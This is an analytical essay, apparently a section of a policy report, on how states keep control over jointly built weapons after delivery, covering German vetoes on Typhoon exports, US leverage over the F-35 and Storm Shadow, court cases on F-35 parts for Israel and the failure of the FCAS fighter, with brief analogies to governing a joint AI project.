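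Germany refused to release new Typhoons to Saudi Arabia for a little over five years. It changed its position because the Gaza war had made the Saudi air force useful to Israel, whose security Germany considers its own responsibility. British pressure had earlier secured an exemption for existing programmes, but not the release of the new aircraft.

The main consequence for Britain was the delay of an order that Aviation Week valued at more than £5 billion. It was still unsigned almost six years after the memorandum of intent. Germany was probably not the only cause, since such memoranda often take years to become contracts. But the delay gave competitors time. Saudi Arabia seriously considered the Rafale (Shephard's *Sky high diplomacy*), and in early 2024 the press reported that it might divide its order between Britain and France. RAND's commentary suggested that Saudi Arabia might want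 to reduce the risk of future restrictions on spare parts. If so, lifting the embargo could not fully repair the damage, because Saudi Arabia had learned that Germany could interrupt support for aircraft the Saudis already owned.

### The Turkish sale

Turkey announced in November 2023 that it wanted 40 Typhoons. Britain, Italy and Spain supported the sale, but Germany withheld its consent. Turkey belongs to NATO, so German export principles normally treat it more favourably than Saudi Arabia. The main stated concern was Turkey's tension with Greece, another NATO member (Bloomberg's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025)). German newspapers also linked the continued refusal in spring 2025 to the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the main rival of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

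Turkey had an alternative to the Typhoon. In January 2024, shortly after Turkey ratified Sweden's entry into NATO, the US State Department conditionally approved the sale of new F-16 fighters and upgrade kits to Turkey. RAND's Dee thought this made the case for the Typhoon much weaker, but Turkey kept pursuing the aircraft.

Friedrich Merz became German chancellor in May 2025, and Overt Defense attributes the change of policy to his coalition, which was more open to selling arms to allies. Party politics cannot fully explain the change, since the Social Democrats sat in both governments. On 23 July the German security council, a committee of senior ministers, approved the export of 40 aircraft, and the defence ministry sent Ankara written confirmation. The British and Turkish defence ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in Istanbul a few hours before Berlin announced its approval,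 according to TRT World's *Germany clears final hurdle for Eurofighter jet deal with Türkiye* (2025).

On 27 October 2025 Britain and Turkey signed a contract for 20 new Typhoons. The British government valued it at up to £8 billion, said it would support 20,000 jobs, and expected the first delivery in 2030. Turkey also planned to buy 24 second-hand Typhoons from Qatar and Oman, which could deliver them much sooner than Britain could build new ones.

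Germany's refusal ended about 20 months after the Turkish announcement. Unlike Saudi Arabia, Turkey signed within months of the German approval, so the visible effect was a delay rather than a lost customer. It is impossible to tell whether Turkey would have ordered more than 20 new aircraft in 2023.

Germany retains some influence after delivery because spare parts made in Germany still need German approval. Britain's standing licence now lets British firms send Typhoon parts to Turkey for maintenance (UK government, *Open General Export Licence*, 2026), but it covers only exports from Britain.

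### The case for refusing

The German case against these sales concerns how buyers may use the aircraft. A Typhoon can serve for decades, and the seller cannot know which wars its owner will fight. In 2006 the German government assumed that Saudi Arabia would remain a stabilising power, but by 2015 the kingdom was leading an air campaign in Yemen. By 2018 the UN had accused the Saudi-led coalition of grave violations of children's rights in attacks on schools and hospitals. German export policy rules out a licence, as a matter of principle, where there is sufficient suspicion that the recipient will use the arms for internal repression or systematic human rights abuses. On this view, a government must be able to reconsider a sale even after its partners have signed a contract.

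Mutschler (2019), in *Für eine strenge Rüstungsexportkontrolle in Deutschland und Europa*, argued that weapons are instruments of force, so a state should judge their sale by criteria similar to those for using force itself. He would allow exports outside NATO and the EU only in exceptional cases that the state explicitly justifies. In *Gegenseitiges Vertrauen durch gemeinsame Exportkontrolle*, the Green politicians Keul and Bütikofer (2019) welcomed the savings from joint projects but opposed planning such projects as export successes from the start. They wanted governments to examine potential buyers more closely.

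Germany's embargo delayed the supply of 48 more Typhoons to Saudi Arabia. It arguably achieved little in Yemen, because Saudi Arabia already had its first 72 and Germany's partners continued to support them, but a government can reasonably decline to supply a war even if someone else will. German policy was also uneven. In 2023 Berlin reportedly approved A400M transport aircraft for the United Arab Emirates, which had fought in the same war, while still refusing Typhoons for Saudi Arabia.

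### The case for selling

The British case is mainly about Germany's reliability. Germany had accepted the rule against hindering sales in 1986, applied it to Saudi Arabia in 2006, and restated it in 2018. Its partners had invested and signed contracts on that basis. On this view, if Germany wanted a veto, it should have negotiated one before the partners divided the production work. Hunt warned Maas that Germany risked losing credibility as a partner, a complaint that does not depend on whether the Saudi sale was a good idea.

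Jobs were the other main concern. Britain does about 37 per cent of the manufacturing of each Typhoon, according to Airforce Technology. It also needs orders to keep skilled workers employed until its next fighter reaches production, which RAND's commentary expected in 2030 or later. When the Turkish memorandum was signed, the defence secretary, John Healey, argued that the sale would also strengthen NATO's collective defence (AJ Bell's *UK signs agreement paving the way for export of Typhoon jets to Turkey*). German industry had made a similar complaint in 2019, when Atzpodien, head of the German defence industry association, wrote in *Deutscher Rüstungsexport* that Germany's principles were already about as restrictive as possible and that the Saudi restrictions affected both companies and cohesion with Germany's partners.

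Hunt's warning that Saudi Arabia might turn to Russia or China was less convincing, because the alternative the Saudis took most seriously was French. Losing the sale to France would still hurt British industry, but it would not give a hostile power influence. The argument from jobs applies to any customer, however it behaves, so it can't by itself justify a particular sale. But Britain could fairly ask Germany to object early and consistently.

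### Designing weapons without German parts

Descôtes (2019), then the French ambassador in Berlin, had already complained about "German-free" equipment a year before the French senators described it in 2020. *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen* argues that companies make investment decisions that bind them for decades, so legal uncertainty about German parts drives them to other suppliers.

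Avoiding German parts works best for small, standard components such as sensors or electronics. Replacing the Typhoon's centre fuselage would mean replacing Germany as a partner, which is feasible only at the start of a new programme. Analysts told Shephard that the other Typhoon partners had warned German politicians of this, saying that Germany's export policy would have consequences beyond the present aircraft.

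It is uncertain how far companies have gone in redesigning products without German parts. The main accounts come from French officials, British ministers and industry representatives, who all wanted Germany to relax its rules, and none of them has produced a count of such products. The German government rejected the charge of unpredictability in 2023. Asked what it was doing about the trend, it pointed to the commitment to European cooperation in its export principles.

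Still, the incentive to replace a supplier's part weakens that supplier's control over time. Germany could stop a Typhoon sale because its partners had assigned it the centre fuselage in the 1980s and could not reassign the work. A supplier of a replaceable part may be able to stop one sale, but the next version of the product may not contain its part.

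## F-35 and Storm Shadow: American control after delivery

The Typhoon partners have similar enough influence that any of them can hold up the others. In the F-35 programme, the United States paid for most of the development, is buying most of the aircraft, and can cut off one user's software and spare parts while still supplying the rest. Other partners make parts that the whole fleet needs, but they can't withhold them from a single user. The United States also has some control over Storm Shadow, a Franco-British cruise missile that it did not help develop, because the missile has American components.

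### What the partners paid for

When full development of the F-35 began in 2001, the Pentagon sorted its foreign partners into three levels. Britain was the only Level 1 partner and paid about $2 billion. It took part in choosing Lockheed Martin's design, helped set the requirements and had senior posts in the programme office. At Level 2, Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million, for fewer posts and less influence. At Level 3, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid roughly $110 million to $175 million and got little more than a representative in the office and early information.

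These levels mattered mainly during development. Under a memorandum that they updated in 2021, the partners share production and support costs largely according to how many aircraft they plan to buy. *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), a High Court judgment on British exports, reports that the programme now has eight partners and 12 customers that buy through the American government. No partner can change how the programme works without the others' agreement. This protects small partners from unwelcome changes, but it also preserves the existing arrangements, most of which the Americans run.

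### Software, mission data and spare parts

Britain tried to get more access to the F-35's technology than the other partners. In 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, threatened to pull out of the programme unless Britain received the technology to operate the aircraft independently. He signed the next agreement that December after American assurances. In November 2009, however, Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code, the instructions from which engineers build the aircraft's software. He said American engineers would write and distribute the upgrades.

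Pilots also depend on mission data, files of radar and radio signatures that let the aircraft recognise enemy air defences. The files must be kept current because opponents can change their radars. Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a shared laboratory, and Norway and Italy in another, but both laboratories are at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Israel has more independence, although it joined as a customer rather than a partner. It has fitted its own electronic-warfare equipment and services its aircraft at home. It presumably got these terms through its political weight in Washington, since it had paid far less towards development than Britain.

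F-35 users also wait for the same upgrades. From July 2023 to July 2024 the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s because the software for their improved computers was not ready, which delayed deliveries to countries such as Denmark and Belgium. Those countries had no other source of software, so they had to wait even though nobody intended to punish them.

Spare parts come from a common stock, the Global Spares Pool. The US government owns all of the programme's spares and support equipment, including those that other states made or store. A partner that needs a part draws it from the pool and cannot count on getting one that its own industry made. Pooling should let users manage with fewer spares than if each kept a full set, but it also makes them depend on whoever manages the stock. Business AM's *Meer dan een miljoen onderdelen voor F-35-gevechtsvliegtuigen vermist* (November 2026) reported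 that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, had found no accurate data on $31 billion of F-35 spares, and that fragmented software prevented officials from tracking millions of parts in real time.

### Turkey's removal

Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s. In 2017 it ordered the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and American officials feared its radars would collect data that could help Russia detect the F-35.

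Turkey's removal took less than four months. In April 2019 the Pentagon stopped sending F-35 equipment to Turkey. In June the acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, wrote to his Turkish counterpart that Turkish pilots and staff would have to leave by 31 July unless Turkey gave up the Russian S-400. The first components arrived on 12 July, and the White House announced Turkey's removal five days later. American officials said the other partners supported the decision. Turkey objected that the partners' memorandum gave nobody the power to expel a member. The Americans could act without such a power because they ran the training bases and controlled deliveries. The remaining partners signed the 2021 memorandum without Turkey.

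Turkish firms had been making more than 900 of the F-35's parts. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, estimated in 2019 that Turkey would lose about $9 billion of future work and that moving production elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. Turkey made centre fuselages, the section that gives Germany its power over Typhoon exports, but Northrop Grumman already made most of the F-35's in California. The manufacturers kept buying some Turkish parts for about two years after Turkey's removal from the programme, because replacing suppliers took longer than excluding Turkey as a customer.

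Turkey had formally received its first aircraft at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but none reached Turkey. The US Air Force later bought eight that Lockheed Martin had built for the Turkish air force. Turkey says it paid about $1.4 billion, and it spent the following years demanding the aircraft or compensation.

Congress made it illegal to transfer F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400, and in December 2020 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency. In July 2026 Trump said he would lift them (Pamuk and Hayatsever (2026), in *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 and would get F-35s. According to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to verify that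 the S-400s were gone before any sale, and nobody had named a recipient for them or a timetable. Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump's push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026) reported that the Democrats' control of Congress is a further obstacle. Seven years after its removal, Turkey therefore needs the consent of an American president, and probably of a reluctant Congress, to rejoin a programme it helped to finance.

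### The argument over a kill switch

In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also disable their F-35s. A spokesman for the German electronics company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but that Washington could more easily ground the aircraft by blocking access to its mission-planning systems. The F-35 programme office replied that no kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft.

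Nobody has publicly produced evidence of a remote off switch in the F-35, such as a piece of code, a document or an aircraft that stopped working on command. Its users cannot rule one out, because they don't have the source code, but technical possibility alone doesn't show that a switch exists. The United States would also have reason not to build one, because an enemy might find it, and if an ally found it, the United States would struggle to sell another fighter.

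The power to withhold updates and parts, by contrast, is well documented, and the United States used something close to it when it kept Turkey's aircraft. A European air force that lost American support could probably fly for a while with the spares on its bases and the mission data already loaded. After that, fewer of its aircraft would work each month, and its pilots would know less about the radars they faced. The decline would be slow enough to leave time for negotiation in peacetime, but perhaps not in war.

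An AI project would have to choose between these two kinds of dependence. Whoever hosts a model can switch it off remotely, as users of two Anthropic models discovered in June 2026. A partner that holds the weights is closer to an F-35 operator who has lost support, except that the weights do not wear out.

### British parts in the common pool

On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law, and its published criteria rule out a licence where there is a clear risk that the recipient will use the goods to seriously violate that law. Ministers exempted F-35 parts from the suspension unless they could identify the parts as going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court to declare the exemption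 unlawful.

Britain makes the second-largest share of the F-35's components, after the United States, and is the only supplier of many of them. British parts, including the ejection seats and tail sections, go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan and to the spares pool, from which Israel can draw. Al-Haq argued that Britain could tell the pool's operators not to give British parts to Israel. Keith Bethell, the defence ministry's Director General Air, gave evidence that neither the operators nor the assembly plants would have to follow such an instruction, because it would change the programme and so require consensus. British officials had raised the matter informally with the programme office from early 2024, without success.

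The two judges, Males and Steyn, accepted this in June 2025. They held that ministers faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the programme, and that the ministers' decision was rational. The defence secretary had advised that suspending British parts even briefly would disrupt the whole fleet and weaken NATO. The judges also refused to decide whether the exports broke the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty or the Genocide Convention. Parliament had not made those treaties part of domestic law in the relevant respects, and the judges thought such questions of foreign policy and security belonged to ministers who answer to Parliament.

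Al-Haq accepted that the government's reasons could justify departing from its licensing criteria, which allow ministers to announce exceptions. But it argued that ministers had assessed how serious the consequences of suspending exports would be, and not how serious the consequences of continuing them would be in Gaza. The judges rejected this criticism. According to the press summary in the Court of Appeal's *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), the appeal judges refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025, partly because ministers had never claimed to apply the criteria to the exempted parts. Such a refusal normally ends a case.

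The memorandum remains secret, and much of the evidence about the talks with partners came in closed hearings, so the public cannot check how strict the consensus rule is. But the government's evidence was challenged, and a special advocate, a lawyer who sees secret evidence and represents the claimant's interests, conceded that Britain could not by itself keep its parts from Israel.

The ruling leaves British export criteria with little force over a weapon that relies on a common pool of parts. The more essential Britain's parts are, the more a refusal to supply them harms its allies, and the harder that refusal is for ministers to justify. Britain could have asked for a right to exclude particular users when it negotiated the memorandum. The United States would have had little reason to agree, because other partners might then have excluded users that Washington wanted to supply.

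### Parts in a Dutch warehouse

The Netherlands hosts one of the F-35 programme's three international parts hubs, according to NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts*. The United States owns the parts, but they leave Woensdrecht air base under a Dutch licence. In December 2023 Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued to stop deliveries to Israel (DutchNews.nl (2025)). They lost the first case, but on 12 February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague gave the government seven days to stop exports and transit of the parts to Israel. The government complied by amending its general licences, which allow deliveries to many states without separate applications.

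The appeal court left one way to resume deliveries. If Israel went to war with another state or group in the region, the government could issue a new licence on condition that Israel did not use its F-35s in Gaza. After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the Dutch government considered the first condition met and began talks with Israel about the second, but it did not resume the deliveries.

The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) set the appeal ruling aside on 3 October 2025, although the export ban stayed in force. It held that a minister has no duty to review an existing licence when circumstances change, but that a minister who does review one must withdraw permission if there is a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. The court agreed with the appeal judges that the minister had used the wrong test, but held that they should not have assessed the risk themselves. It gave the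 minister six weeks to reassess the risk under the correct test. This reasoning gives future ministers an incentive not to review general licences, though they would have to defend that choice in parliament.

The Dutch government decided on 14 November to keep Israel off the licence. A ceasefire had begun in Gaza a month earlier, and ministers thought it too soon to judge whether it would last (Dutch government, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2025). They reviewed the licence again in mid-May 2026, kept the exclusion and promised another review within six months (Dutch government, *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026*, 2026).

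PAX, one of the claimants, reports in its statement *Crucial victory* that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024. But the ban does not cover parts that the Netherlands sends to other countries, even if those countries build them into Israeli aircraft or pass them on. Males and Steyn concluded that the Netherlands restricted indirect exports no more than Britain did. Both governments stopped the shipments they could identify as bound for Israel and stayed in the programme.

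A partner in a joint AI project would find it even harder to withhold its contribution from one user, because nobody can separate it from the finished weights. A partner that cares who uses the model should therefore seek a say over hosting, which would be worth more to it than a large share of the development work.

### An American component in a Franco-British missile

Storm Shadow, which France calls SCALP, is an air-launched cruise missile with a range of more than 250 kilometres. The European manufacturer MBDA makes it for Britain and France. The United States is not a partner in the project, but its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to American military components wherever they end up. A foreign manufacturer that builds such a component into its own weapon needs the State Department's written approval to sell the weapon to another country.

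ITAR has no de minimis rule, so an ITAR-controlled component worth 1 per cent of a missile makes the whole missile subject to American consent. Under the Franco-German-Spanish agreement, a component worth that little would normally qualify for easy approval, unless it was on the list of exclusions. American law also bars the president from consenting to a transfer that the United States would not make itself. An ally that uses an American part is therefore bound by American policy towards the countries it sells to. The US Commerce Department's rules for less sensitive goods are looser, and for most destinations they do not cover foreign products with 25 per cent American content or less. That exemption would not help a state that wanted to move a rack of American AI chips to a partner, because the chips are themselves American goods.

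France ran into ITAR when it tried to sell SCALP to Egypt. Egypt had bought 24 French Rafale fighters in 2015 and wanted the missile for them while it negotiated for 12 more aircraft. In early 2018 the French press reported that Washington was refusing to approve an American component. Florence Parly, the French defence minister, told a parliamentary committee that year that France was at the mercy of the Americans for such parts. She doubted that France could do without American components entirely, but wanted MBDA to develop a substitute for this one. The substitute could hardly have been ready in time for the Egyptian sale. The missile was not the only obstacle, since French officials also worried about whether Egypt could pay. Egypt ordered no more Rafales until 2021, when it bought 30.

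### Permission to fire into Russia

Britain began supplying Storm Shadow to Ukraine in May 2023, and France followed with SCALP that summer. Ukraine had promised Britain that it would use the missiles only within its own recognised territory, which includes Crimea. A donor can ask for such a promise about any weapon. For much of 2024, Ukraine asked its allies to release it from this limit so that it could hit airfields and depots in Russia.

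In May 2024 the British foreign secretary, David Cameron, said that Ukraine had the right to strike inside Russia with British weapons, but Ukraine did not yet fire Storm Shadow missiles there. In September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, discussed such strikes with Joe Biden in Washington but announced no decision. Press reports said that Britain needed the agreement of France, its partner in the missile, and of the United States, which supplied components and guidance data. On 17 November American newspapers reported that Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Three days later Ukraine fired Storm Shadows at Russia's Kursk region.

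The governments have not published the terms, so it is unclear what gave Washington influence over Ukraine's use of Storm Shadow. Re-export consent is the obvious legal basis, because the United States could have attached conditions on use when it approved the transfer to Ukraine. American data may have mattered more. Storm Shadow can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps, which makes it less vulnerable to the jamming of satellite signals, and several reports said it relied on American data for targets in Russia. Britain may also have been unwilling to act without its main ally while Russia was threatening to retaliate. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration had been restricting Ukraine's use of such missiles, which it could do because they relied on American targeting data, and that it had now relaxed its control. Trump denied any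 American involvement.

Washington could not physically stop a Storm Shadow already mounted on a Ukrainian aircraft. A country that supplies a component has strong control over the weapon's sale, because the manufacturer needs that country's licence before it can deliver. The country's control over use is weaker and depends on what the user will need next. Ukraine had a small stock of Storm Shadows and wanted more, as well as American air-defence missiles and intelligence, so it had good reason to respect a restriction that nobody could physically enforce. A state with a full arsenal and its own maps could have ignored the restriction.

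## The Future Combat Air System: the dispute over design leadership and know-how

The F-35 left its European users dependent on American software and spare parts. In 2017 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project for a European fighter that could compete with the F-35. The new aircraft would replace France's Rafale and Germany's Typhoon around 2040. Spain joined in 2019. Recent estimates put the cost at €80 billion to €100 billion. In June 2026 Macron and Friedrich Merz gave up the joint fighter before the companies had built even a demonstrator.

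### One leader and three equal shares

*The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a study for a German foreign policy institute, describes the programme's seven work areas. Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, led the fighter, with the German and Spanish arms of Airbus as its partners. Airbus's German arm led the accompanying drones and the combat cloud, a secure network that would link aircraft, drones and sensors. Safran of France and MTU of Germany shared the engine, and the Spanish electronics company Indra led the sensors. The other two areas were stealth and simulation. All seven had to move from one phase to the next together, so that the parts would fit.

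Dassault's leadership of the fighter was part of a wider bargain in which Germany would lead a joint tank and the Eurodrone, a large military drone. While France and Germany were the only partners, Dassault expected to share the work on the fighter equally with Airbus. When Spain joined, the governments agreed that each state would pay a third of the cost and its companies would do a third of the work. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so Dassault now led an aircraft on which Airbus would do two thirds of the work.

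Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, told a French Senate committee (2021) that the companies had split the fighter's development into 92 work packages. Roughly 42 would be joint, 20 led by Dassault and 30 by Airbus. Trappier said he had accepted this in late 2020 because Dassault kept the packages that shape the whole design, including the flight controls, the cockpit and the final judgement on stealth. Early in 2021 Airbus asked for a more equal split of those packages too, and he refused.

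The three states had asked Dassault to answer for the aircraft's safety, performance, cost and timetable, and he argued that it could not do so if it had to negotiate every trade-off. He also objected to the proposed arbitration by the three governments, since any two could outvote France. Dassault had earlier led the Neuron, a stealth drone that six countries built for about €450 million, but France had paid half of that, compared with a third in FCAS.

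According to the French Senate's *Improve industrial cooperation* (2020), the German side held that German taxpayers had a right to as many jobs as French taxpayers for the same investment. Many members of the Bundestag also regarded Airbus as partly French, because the French and German states each own about a tenth of it. Some on the German side thought France had been given the best work areas, but the French senators disagreed because they considered the cloud and the drones just as essential as the fighter.

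Germany and Spain had also joined partly to learn. The French preferred what negotiators called the "best athlete" principle, under which the company with proven competence leads each task. This is efficient, but it keeps experience with the companies that already have it. The French Senate acknowledged in 2020 that the principle might not suit partners who wanted to gain new skills.

### What Dassault would share and what it would not

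Dassault's background knowledge was mainly the design rules, methods and test results behind the Mirage and the Rafale. The foreground knowledge would include the new fighter's drawings and software.

France and Germany signed eight principles on intellectual property in December 2019. The companies would not have to reveal their background, meaning the know-how they brought to the programme. The company that conceived and designed something within the programme would own it, but would give the others what they needed to support and develop the aircraft, without the whole "manufacturing recipe". This made the division of work packages even more important, because the leader of a package would presumably own most of the new knowledge in it. An argument about who led the flight controls was therefore also an argument about who would know how to build them afterwards.

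Germany wanted more precise guarantees before it paid for the next phase. In February 2020 the Bundestag attached six conditions to a German contribution of €77.5 million. One required the government to list key national technologies in FCAS and the joint tank, and to ensure that Germany could design, produce and obtain them. The head of the German air force, Ingo Gerhartz, ruled out "black boxes", meaning equipment that the buyer cannot understand, copy or modify. According to Defense News' *Companies seek end to haggling over FCAS rights* (2021), he wanted companies to be able to pass intellectual property to one another so that each partner could develop the aircraft further on its own.

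Trappier told the senators that FCAS would contain no black boxes, and that the states would know everything in the aircraft and could even modify it. But he said he would not sign a contract that obliged Dassault to hand over its background know-how, because one can know how a system works without knowing the rules its designers followed.

Suppose Germany wanted to fit a new German missile to its fighters in 2050. The missile would change the aircraft's weight and airflow, so engineers would have to adjust the flight-control software. Under Dassault's terms, the German engineers would have the software, its documentation and the right to change it, but not Dassault's records of which designs it had tried and rejected, or its methods for judging how far a change can go before the aircraft becomes unsafe. They could hire Dassault or work out the limits themselves through years of testing.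 Dassault would consider Germany free to modify its aircraft, while Germany would see itself as dependent on a French company each time it did so.

The SeaSparrow exception for indispensable background would hardly have satisfied Germany, because the state that supplied the background decides when the exception applies, and in FCAS that state would usually have been France.

Airbus's own position is less clear. *The FCAS “Bras de Fer”* (Tran, 2021) reported that the company sought full access to Dassault's fighter technology. *An Update on European Defense Industrial Cooperation* (SLDinfo, 2021) explained that background from the Mirage and Rafale would help Airbus's engineers understand the foreground. But Airbus had told the French senators in 2020 that the need to protect background was self-evident, and Trappier said in 2021 that his quarrel on this point was with the governments, not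 Airbus. Airbus has background of its own to protect, so it may have supported the principle while hoping for an exception in this case.

Trappier also asked what would protect Dassault if it handed over its background know-how and the partners cancelled the programme two years later. He said he might share it once a long programme had built up trust, and mentioned 2039. Safran and the French electronics company Thales took the same view of their engine and radar technology. The partners cancelled the fighter five years after he spoke, and within days Airbus was leading a group that hoped to build another one. His fear was reasonable, although Dassault's refusal to share was also one of the reasons for the cancellation.

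Partners in an AI project would probably argue less over later adaptations, since any state with the weights can fine-tune the model itself, and more over the methods for training the next model. Like Trappier, the lead company would have reason to refuse to share those methods, because engineers cannot give back what they have learned if the project ends.

### The compromises of 2021 and 2022

The negotiators needed one agreement between the governments and another between the companies, and the governments reached theirs first. SLDinfo's *FCAS Next Steps* (2021) reported that ministers and the main companies had settled the question of intellectual property on 14 May 2021. The three states would contribute equally to a budget of about €3.5 billion for a demonstrator of the fighter and work on its engine. Joël Barre, the head of French arms procurement, told deputies that the agreement covered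 the years to 2027 and would end with a prototype in flight (French National Assembly, *Compte rendu n° 65*, 2021).

The companies still had to turn this into a contract. Airbus was still asking Dassault for background at the end of the year, whatever the ministers had agreed about it. According to Janes, Trappier disclosed in March 2022 that he had taken his engineers off the programme until Airbus signed.

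The companies announced their own agreement in December 2022, after the French and German governments had pressed them to compromise. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Trappier said that the agreement confirmed Dassault as prime contractor, responsible for the whole aircraft, and protected its know-how (Dassault Aviation). His description suggests that he had won both arguments, although Dassault still had only a third of the work and the joint packages still needed Airbus's consent. Archambault thinks that the compromise at best postponed the break, and may have hastened it by pushing the companies into the next phase before they had resolved their differences.

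### The argument over subcontractors

The 2022 contract paid for technology development. The next phase, building the demonstrator, required the companies to settle who would make what, and the dispute reopened in spring 2025. Press reports said that Dassault was demanding 80 per cent of the work on the fighter. The company denied this, but the German side took the reports as proof that Dassault had never accepted an equal three-way split.

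By that autumn Dassault's known demand was lower. According to SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025), it wanted 51 per cent of the work, clear authority as prime contractor and protection of its intellectual property. Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but insisted on its own share of the work.

Trappier wanted to choose the subcontractors. He had complained to the senators in 2021 that no other large technological project imposed both suppliers and three states as arbiters on the company responsible for it. He argued that Dassault could deliver a better and cheaper aircraft on time if it could choose freely. But the choice of subcontractors also decides where the jobs go. If Dassault made that choice, Germany and Spain would have to trust a French company to give their industries a fair return.

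If the three states had paid equally for €3 billion of work on the fighter, France would have contributed €1 billion, but under the 51 per cent demand Dassault would have received about €1.5 billion. Germany and Spain would have paid the difference. France could have compensated them with work in other areas. Trappier denied that he wanted German money to strengthen French industry. In Germany, the aerospace industry association, Airbus's works council and the metalworkers' union called on the government to protect German industry.

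Ministers could not settle the dispute. Sébastien Lecornu, then the French defence minister, said in July 2025 that governments decide and industry executes, but several deadlines passed without a decision. That September, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners had not even agreed on the size of the aircraft. By November, officials were considering dropping the fighter and keeping the combat cloud.

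Then, in February 2026, Merz questioned the fighter itself, saying that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, and that the German armed forces did not. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, proposed building two versions, one for each set of needs. This was a logical answer to Merz's point and would also have given Airbus an aircraft of its own to lead, but it made relations worse. At the start of March Trappier told *Le Monde* that Airbus no longer wanted to work with Dassault. At his annual press conference on 4 March, the slide about the programme showed only its name and a question mark (Barone, 2026, *SCAF's question mark*).

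The French and German governments made a last attempt to broker a compromise that month. In early June, Macron and Merz met on the sidelines of a summit in Montenegro and jointly concluded that they could not break the deadlock, according to two German officials cited in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). Macron's office gave a slightly different account, saying that the German authorities had decided they could not put further pressure on the companies, according to *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed* (Müller and Issel, 2026).

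### Why the fighter failed

Fiott (2026) describes suspicion on both sides. The French feared that Airbus and Germany wanted Dassault's technology to build fighters on their own later. The Germans thought Dassault wanted them to pay for the aircraft without controlling it or developing any technology in common. Both suspicions had some basis. Germany openly said it wanted to be able to develop the aircraft further by itself, and Dassault openly refused to share the knowledge that would have made this easier.

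The different military needs that Merz cited are real, but they do not fit the timing. France had wanted a nuclear-capable carrier aircraft from the beginning, and Fiott notes that the three states had agreed on common requirements. When the programme stalled in 2021 and 2022, the companies were arguing about work packages and know-how. The needs also differed in ways that Merz did not mention. France wanted one aircraft for many roles, while Germany had ordered F-35s and wanted the new fighter mainly for stealth, electronic warfare and air combat. These differences probably made it easier for Germany to leave a project that was already stuck. They also show that, nine years after the launch, the governments had still not decided what they were building.

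The engine gives the best evidence on company rivalry. Safran and MTU worked for the same governments and under the same rule of equal shares as the fighter companies, but they formed a joint company, gave the front of the engine to MTU and the rear to Safran, and agreed in advance who would maintain it. Spain's late arrival caused trouble there too, because the Spanish firm ITP got some of the work but no ownership. Still, work on the engine, the sensors and the cloud did not stall as work on the fighter did. German officials and industry experts told Archambault that the obstacle was Dassault, not French industry as a whole.

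The comparison with the engine is not quite fair to Dassault. Engineers can divide an engine into two parts and agree on how the parts connect. A fighter's shape, weight, stealth and flight controls all affect one another, so someone has to make the final choice. The engine also had to be much more powerful than those of the Rafale and the Typhoon, which gave both engine companies something new to learn. Dassault already knew how to build a fighter alone, so sharing offered it little. Fiott concludes that joint projects work better in fields that no partner has yet mastered.

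Training an AI model resembles designing the fighter more than building the engine. Partners can divide the data, chips and testing, but one team has to run the main training and decide what to do when it goes wrong. A company that could train a comparable model alone would have little reason to accept equal partners, unless they brought money or computing power it could not get elsewhere.

Trappier blamed Dassault's minority position, but Archambault calls this a fig leaf. All three partners on the fighter, Dassault and the two arms of Airbus, had to agree, so nobody could outvote Dassault. This is a fair objection to the claim that Airbus could impose its will. It does not answer Trappier's other complaint, that Dassault could not impose its own, because the consensus rule let Dassault block decisions it opposed but did not let it lead.

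Fear of German export refusals probably mattered less. The Typhoon had given France good reason to worry, and Trappier told the senators that exports would be important to the programme's economics. But the three governments signed their export agreement in September 2021, and the later quarrels Müller and Issel describe were over control, technology, patents and the division of future revenue. According to Archambault, Trappier saw little reason to share the benefits of exporting. He seems to have been more concerned about Airbus's part in future sales than about a German veto over them.

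Archambault places most of the blame on the governments, which left basic decisions to the companies. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that governments have few tools to make an unwilling company cooperate. The two views are compatible. The governments had promised Dassault the leadership and every state an equal share, and they expected the companies to reconcile these promises. By the time the governments tried to do so themselves, Dassault and Airbus each had reason to think they would do better apart.

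### What survived

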